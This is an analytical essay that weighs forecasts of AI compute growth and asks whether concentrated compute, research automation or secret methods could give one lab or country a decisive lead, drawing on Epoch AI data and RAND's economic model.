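*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's AI compute will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That is about 2.2× a year, with better chips contributing 1.35× and higher production 1.65×. It also projects that the leading company's share will grow about 1.5× a year, so that company's compute will grow 3.4× a year.

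Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader. The table gives each developer's projected share of the compute in use worldwide. For Google, Meta and China, the share includes only compute devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
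| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |

China's total share of compute hardly changes in this forecast, but its share of AGI development rises because Dean expects the country to devote 90 per cent of its compute to that work and pool it in a single national effort. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that the production estimates almost completely ignore Chinese chipmakers. Dean does discuss them elsewhere in the forecast, and expects their chips to stay about three years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's small output in 2026 suggests that leaving them out of the production estimates made little difference.

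Even at the end of 2027, the projected leader has only 1.25 times as much compute as Google and 1.7 times as much as China. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, those ratios would by themselves give leads of about one month and two and a half months. The forecast therefore does not predict a decisive lead from cluster size alone. Dean expected a lead to compound because the leader would earn more money to spend on compute and would automate its own research.

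### Two sceptical forecasts

In 2021, the essay *larger language models may disappoint you* challenged the idea that scaling would produce much more capable systems. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but this would lead to little.

Many people began to doubt that compute gave a lasting edge in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* describes speculation that very large data centres might no longer be the bottleneck for AI progress. If so, owning the largest one would do little to protect a developer from rivals with better methods.

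### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | Made | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster has 1 million H100e and uses 1 GW in about 2026 (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Colossus 2 had 1.11 million in June and passed 1.2 GW in November | Correct |
| Largest cluster uses 100 GW in about 2030 (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Not due | Cannot be judged yet, but looks too high |
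| World has 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 (Dean) | April 2025 | Companies had sold 20.2 million | Correct |
| A training run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 (Dean) | April 2025 | GPT-4.5 probably used 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | Probably too high |
| Leader has 20% of world compute and China 12% at the end of 2027 (Dean) | April 2025 | OpenAI used 10–15% at the end of 2025 | Cannot be judged yet |
| Larger networks become more capable (Gwern) | 2020 | Usually true, with exceptions such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Mostly correct |
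| Larger models are no "smarter" than GPT-3 | 2021 | Later models are far better at reasoning | Wrong, though not only because of scale |
| Owner of the largest cluster leads (an inference from these forecasts) | No clear date | Colossus 2's owner ranked fourth in September | Wrong for single sites |
| A few American laboratories pull far ahead through secret methods (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | Leading open and Chinese models were four to eight months behind in most measurements | Wrong so far, unless secrets leaked |
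| Huge data centres no longer limit progress (a view CSIS reported) | Early 2025 | DeepSeek still calls compute its main constraint | Mostly wrong |

The rows of Aschenbrenner's table are a factor of ten apart, so any cluster from about 300,000 to 3 million H100e would have counted as roughly right for 2026. The real figures were much closer. His growth rate gives about 180,000 H100e for February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000, and about 830,000 for June 2026. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, almost exactly the rate he assumed. His forecast was bolder than it may look, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time of nine months across 500 systems built since 2019.

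Aschenbrenner's forecast of power use for 2030 is less convincing. Chips have become more efficient, so the record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would draw about 27 gigawatts in August 2030. A trillion dollars would buy a similar amount, about 26 gigawatts, at Epoch AI's estimated price. When the largest clusters had around 100,000 chips, the think tank IFP used American companies' plans to forecast only about five gigawatts by 2030. The cluster could still reach 100 million H100e if chips keep improving quickly.

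His investment forecast for 2026 was slightly low. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were likely to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, though not all of this is for AI. He was right to expect trouble finding power. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, buyers of large gas turbines have faced waits of up to six years. His suggestion that China might build the largest clusters has held up poorly so far. China had the electricity, but Aschenbrenner underestimated how hard it would be to make enough chips. He had, however, called their quantity a critical open question.

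Dean's estimate of the total stock is close to the sales figure in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. He also came close on the leading company's share, which he projected at about 9 per cent of world compute from July 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 9 per cent of everything sold. His forecast for xAI was much too high. He expected the company to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it had only 0.62 million in total at the end of that year.

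Company plans also support Dean's forecast that the leader will use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts that year, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, gives 9.5 gigawatts for Anthropic. However, plans often slip, and if the two companies had nearly equal capacity, neither would be a runaway leader.

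China's projected share is harder to check because Dean counted the compute Chinese developers use, including chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen. Dean had expected China's four largest technology companies alone to own 8 or 9 per cent throughout. Chinese developers are unlikely to reach 12 per cent unless they rent or smuggle at least as much compute as they own.

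The prediction that larger models would disappoint was clearly wrong about how capable language models would become. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3 per cent on a difficult benchmark that Aschenbrenner had expected models to master within a generation or two. But developers also added reinforcement learning and better data, so the score doesn't show how well a larger GPT-3 would have done without them.

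People who doubted that AI developers needed large data centres were partly right about developers behind the frontier, such as the Chinese laboratories, but those at the frontier kept needing more of them.

### Claims too vague to score

No one in this literature clearly predicted that the owner of the largest cluster would have the best model. The closest statement in *Situational Awareness* is that having the most compute "will probably still really matter" after AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner did not specify how much it would matter or how to measure this.

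His claim that "in a few years" secrets would outweigh a cluster 10 or 100 times larger has similar problems. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, an advantage of that size would be worth roughly one to two years. Chinese and open-weight models have not fallen that far behind, even though most of their developers are also short of chips. But Aschenbrenner made an exception for leaks, and outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese developers stole American methods, found their own or relied on distillation. Almost any result would be consistent with his claim unless somebody measures how much leaked.

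The claim that the largest cluster would decide the race also depends on what counts as one cluster, and the record for the largest site changes quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 passed it within weeks. Nobody would expect the best model to change whenever the largest site does. The claim is more plausible if it refers to all of a laboratory's compute, although Anthropic has often beaten OpenAI with less.

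### What a fair scorer should allow for

Laboratories now spread their compute over many sites, so a laboratory's largest site is a poor measure of its total. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for delayed gigawatt projects. Forty such sites would provide about a gigawatt. Developers can also train one model across several campuses. *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, together exceed a gigawatt, with about half of that for AI. Google's rank therefore depends on whether those sites count as one. Aschenbrenner named distributed training as a key uncertainty, because 100 smaller sites would be much easier to power than one giant site.

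A training run may also use only a small part of a laboratory's chips. Aschenbrenner noted that about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training clusters. Dean assumed that OpenAI spent 40 per cent of its 2024 compute on training runs and 4 per cent on research experiments. Epoch AI's later estimate for final training runs was much lower, which helps explain why Dean's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP was probably too high. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. Aschenbrenner's growth rate would give a cluster of 4.2 million H100e by then.

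Close competition in 2026 cannot refute forecasts about what happens once AI does most of the research. Dean expected AI to make research progress 4 times as fast in early 2027, 50 times as fast by the third quarter and 2,000 times as fast by the fourth. He also expected experiments to take 35 per cent of the leader's compute by then. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a rough doubling by October 2026, is not directly comparable, but it suggests that some acceleration had begun.

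This allowance should have a time limit. Dean's dates are specific enough to test. His forecast will have failed if, in December 2027, several laboratories are still within months of each other and AI has made their research only a few times faster. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build much better ones. He gave no date by which the absence of such an explosion would count against his view.

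## Whether concentrated compute could produce a decisive lead

Concentrated compute could probably give a country a lead of about a year over its rivals, but the leader would still have to extend that lead or use it before they recovered. A single company would find each step harder. The argument that compute could produce a decisive lead rests on five premises:

1. One actor can get a much larger share of the world's compute than any rival.
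2. A larger share gives a proportionately larger lead in capability.
3. The lead compounds, because better models earn revenue that buys more compute or because they speed up research.
4. Rivals cannot buy, rent or copy their way back, and cannot block the leader.
5. A lead in capability gives its holder power over rivals.

All five conditions have to hold for the same actor at the same time, and they sometimes conflict. For instance, a company that withholds its best models so that rivals can't copy them gives up some of the revenue it could spend on more chips.

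### One actor's share of the world's compute

A few laboratories could end up using most of the world's AI chips within several years. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together have 20 per cent of world compute, slightly more than its estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year:

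share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 and 80. The formula would pass 100 per cent before the end of the sixth year, so the labs' growth has to slow by then. Once they use nearly all the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling compute every year would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI annually. This spending is already approaching 1 per cent of world output, and five doublings would take it to about a third. That seems possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. AI would still progress if compute grew more slowly, because chips would keep improving and labs could train new models on the compute they already had.

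Two labs that together hold 80 per cent of the world's compute are in a very different position from one lab that holds 80 per cent, because if they split it equally, neither has a compute advantage over the other. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. To reach ten times Anthropic's compute, it would have to grow a third faster than Anthropic for more than six and a half years. But Epoch AI thinks Anthropic has probably been growing faster than OpenAI.

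A government could concentrate compute much more quickly by merging its country's labs. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five American labs with the most compute together used roughly 35 to 45 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even without a merger, the United States has a large advantage over China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the two countries, cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The first premise is therefore close to true of the United States, but no company is near that position.

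### How much capability a larger share buys

Capability does not rise in proportion to compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, having ten times the compute equals about 11 months of that growth, and having a hundred times equals only about 22 months.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. The lag formula suggests that chips alone would not be enough, because eleven times the compute gives a lead of 11.6 months, just short of that range. A 24-month lead requires 144 times the effective compute, so American methods and data would also have to be about 13 times as efficient as Chinese ones. If effective compute grows fortyfold a year, the compute advantage gives a lead of less than eight months. Most of Anthropic's range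 thus depends on keeping methods and model outputs away from Chinese labs.

The number of AI workers a country or company can run rises in proportion to its compute, and as Heim argued, that number may eventually matter more than having the best model.

If progress sped up equally for everyone, the lead in months would shrink, but the gap in capability would stay the same. The gap would widen only if the leader sped up more than its rivals.

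### Whether the lead would compound

The best-known claim that concentrated compute could produce a decisive lead comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that China would also have such AI if it could get millions of chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help build better AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

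Amodei said it was unclear whether such a one-sided world would last. His claim was also about a group of countries rather than a single company, since he expected several American companies to have enough chips. Anthropic was less cautious in a May 2026 paper, arguing that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that this loop strengthens as AI does more of the research. It concluded that a compute advantage compounds into an algorithmic advantage and then into a durable lead. The estimates of how easily research labour can replace compute are too uncertain to show how strong this loop is. Anthropic also stands to gain from the controls it recommends.

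There is little sign so far that America's lead has compounded. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Nearly two years later, he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These estimates don't refute his original claim, which assumed that China could not get millions of chips. Chinese labs have rented and smuggled many American chips since then, and AI has only recently begun to speed up research substantially.

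Revenue can increase the ratio of a leader's compute to a rival's, but only if the leader earns more from each chip than the rival does or reinvests a larger share of its revenue. Suppose one lab has ten units of compute, another has five, and both earn enough to double their compute each year. After three years they have 80 and 40 units, so the first still has twice as much. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than doubling each year, but it had less compute than OpenAI, so the growth helped a follower catch up.

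In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, which suggests that no single lab has this advantage to itself. According to Anthropic's policy paper, Chinese labs also use American models in their own research.

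A lab that automated research first would still gain something. Suppose methods normally improve threefold a year, and AI raises one lab's rate to ninefold while its rivals are still at threefold. After one year, the lab has gained an extra factor of three in effective compute, worth about five months. Its lead stops growing when its rivals reach the same rate. For the lead to compound, the lab would have to use those five months to get a further speed-up that its rivals could not match.

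### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 report by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, examines when such feedback could outpace the forces that help followers catch up. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income keep widening. Barring a large outside shock, the follower then has no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time to matter. Under this definition, even a small lead can count as decisive if it keeps growing.

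The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. It tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality (x), in how widely it deploys AI (z) and in hardware (h), as well as the resulting advantage in income (y). Each variable is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the blocs are equal. After the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware does not limit deployment, the advantages change as follows:

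dx/dt = a·x + β·z

dz/dt = b·z + ρ·x

dh/dt = c·h + μ·y

The most important parameter is a, the effect of a quality gap on its own growth. If a is −0.14, imitation and the spread of knowledge halve the gap every five years, other things being equal. If a is +0.14, the gap doubles every five years because better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

A lead can grow even when a is negative. Deploying AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI leads to wider deployment (ρ). Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. The gaps diverge if βρ > ab. For example, if a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04, so β and ρ values of 0.3 are enough because βρ is then 0.09.

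When hardware limits deployment, the leader can reinvest its extra income in chips and data centres. This strengthens its lead if βμ > a(c + μ), where μ measures how strongly an income gap feeds into hardware. If a and c are −0.2 and β is 1, the highest value in the study, μ must exceed about 0.033. In Sytsma's calibration, that corresponds roughly to putting an extra 3 per cent of GDP into AI infrastructure each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI capital spending in 2026 will be equivalent to about 3 per cent of American GDP. A country could probably spend enough to start this loop, but it would have to spend considerably more if the learning effect were weaker.

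Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantages lasted between 3 and 24 months before fading. In about a fifth of the simulations, the gaps between leader and follower tended to close. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. That share ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the gaps were widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps tended to close.

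These percentages say more about the chosen ranges than about the likelihood of dominance. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that better AI would make the leader's quality advantage grow. With the other ranges he used, any positive value of a makes the gaps diverge. The breakdown of extreme outcomes shows how much depends on this assumption:

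| Effect of a quality gap on itself | Expected simulations | Reached a hundredfold income gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows (a above zero) | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Shrinks (a below zero) | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Of the 82 cases in the second row, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and only two from the development flywheel. In the essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time for a hundredfold gap to appear was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing AI progress and 10 years with it.

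The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a calculation in which only the leader automates AI research. Sytsma assumed that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for AI quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals imitate what they can. If rivals automate their own research soon afterwards, the leader loses most of its speed advantage. Given Amodei's account of what is happening across the industry, the highest values of *a* seem unlikely for competing American labs. They are more plausible for a country that can keep both its chips and its best models from a rival.

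### How rivals could get back into the race

The leading American labs share chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC, which profit from having several customers. Only a government can order these suppliers to refuse a rival, as the United States does with China.

A lab can stop rivals from distilling its best models, or using them in their own research, by keeping those models to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A lab that withholds its best models could still earn revenue by selling older ones. If it sold only models at least six months old, rivals that depend on distillation would be up to six months further behind its best internal model.

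Withholding models works only if no other lab sells something better in the meantime. StanislavKrym also quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that held back its models for six months would often lose customers to a competitor, and followers could distil the competitor's model. Withholding is therefore a better strategy for labs acting together, or for a government that can require it, than for one company. Staff who know the methods could still leave, though secrets might become easier to keep if AI did most of the research and fewer people needed to know them.

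Governments could also stop a lead from compounding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits on using AI to improve AI. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure.

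A longer wait could make competition between American labs much more even. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same definition with a 90-day wait, a lab 90 days behind could start using an equally capable model for research on the same day as the leader. But an American law would not bind Chinese labs, which could use the wait to catch up. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risks from AI very low would take many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

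A country that has fallen behind could try to slow the leader down. Sytsma tested this in the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, letting the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy combined limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its research and hardware investment. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. These results assume that the follower can restrict the leader's supplies. China would find that much harder than the United States has, because American companies and their allies control most of the advanced chip supply.

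### From better models to power

Even a hundredfold advantage in income does not necessarily bring control over a rival, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become military or political dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests one way it might. If the country leading in AI grew much faster than all others, it could eventually reach the position Bostrom described without attacking anyone.

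Outgrowing rivals economically would be slow by the standards of AI competition. To become 100 times as rich as an equal rival in 20 years, a country would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. Forethought sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. That is a large omission, because rivals would see the gap widening for years and some of them have nuclear weapons.

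Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts more than he shows about how a small lead in models would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also determine a country's strength. A better model can design a weapon sooner, but someone still has to build it in quantity. Anthropic partly accepts the objection. Its paper says that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster throughout its economy and security services.

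Hacking is probably where a lead of a few months could matter most, because software needs no factories. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with such a model could have exploited those bugs before anyone else knew about them. But the advantage would shrink once defenders got a similar model, so the attacker would have to act quickly and do damage that its victims could not repair.

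A company would have more trouble than a state turning a lead into power. It depends on customers and suppliers, and its government can regulate it or take it over. The government would have a strong reason to do so if the company's lead threatened it. A state can give its best models to its armed forces, restrict foreign access to chips and make several labs work together. It also keeps its lead if one of its companies falls behind another.

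The lead in chips belongs to a coalition, because American chip designers depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States cannot fully control this lead alone, and a serious dispute among the partners could weaken it faster than anything China does.

### Ten times the compute or a tenfold secret

Comparing two imaginary labs helps separate the effects of compute from those of methods. The first has ten times the compute of every rival but publishes all its methods. The second has the same compute as its rivals but uses a secret method that makes its training ten times as efficient. Both labs have ten times their rivals' effective compute, so both start with an 11-month lead.

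Many events would affect the two leads equally. A rival that obtained ten times as many chips would catch up with either lab. If four rivals pooled their compute, either lead would fall to about four months. If either lab stopped buying chips while its rivals' compute quadrupled each year, its lead would disappear in about 20 months.

A leak would threaten only the second lab's lead, which depends on a secret method. Rivals that learned the method would need perhaps three months to train new models and catch up. The first lab's lead depends on its ten gigawatts of data centres. A rival with one gigawatt would need nine more to match it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, those would cost about $340 billion, and construction could take years.

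A financial crisis would threaten the first lab more than the second. By Epoch AI's standard estimate, the first lab's ten gigawatts would cost about $85 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion for the second lab's single gigawatt. If investors stopped lending, the first lab might have to give up chips that its rivals could then rent. The second lab could keep its advantage at little cost until someone else learned or rediscovered its method.

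The compute lead would probably last longer, since rivals were behind for only 9 to 12 months when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's recipe. But the second lab could use its secret to acquire compute, because its lower costs would let it earn more from each chip and attract more investment. If it had three times its rivals' compute by the time the secret leaked, it would still be about five months ahead.

The first lab could extend its lead by no longer publishing its research. With ten times its rivals' compute, it could run far more experiments, and some of them might produce a secret method that is ten times as efficient. It would then have a hundred times its rivals' effective compute and a lead of about 22 months. To catch up, rivals would have to learn the secret and match the lab's hardware. This combination is the most plausible way for concentrated compute to produce a decisive lead, but it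 requires the lab to keep its secrets while hiring staff, selling models and dealing with governments.

The comparison would change if a small group found and kept secret a method thousands of times as efficient as existing ones, as in Byrnes's low-compute scenario. No lab is likely to have thousands of times as much compute as another well-funded lab, so a sudden lead of that size could come only from an idea. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a ten-thousandfold advantage would be worth more than three and a half years of growth, but only while the method stayed secret.
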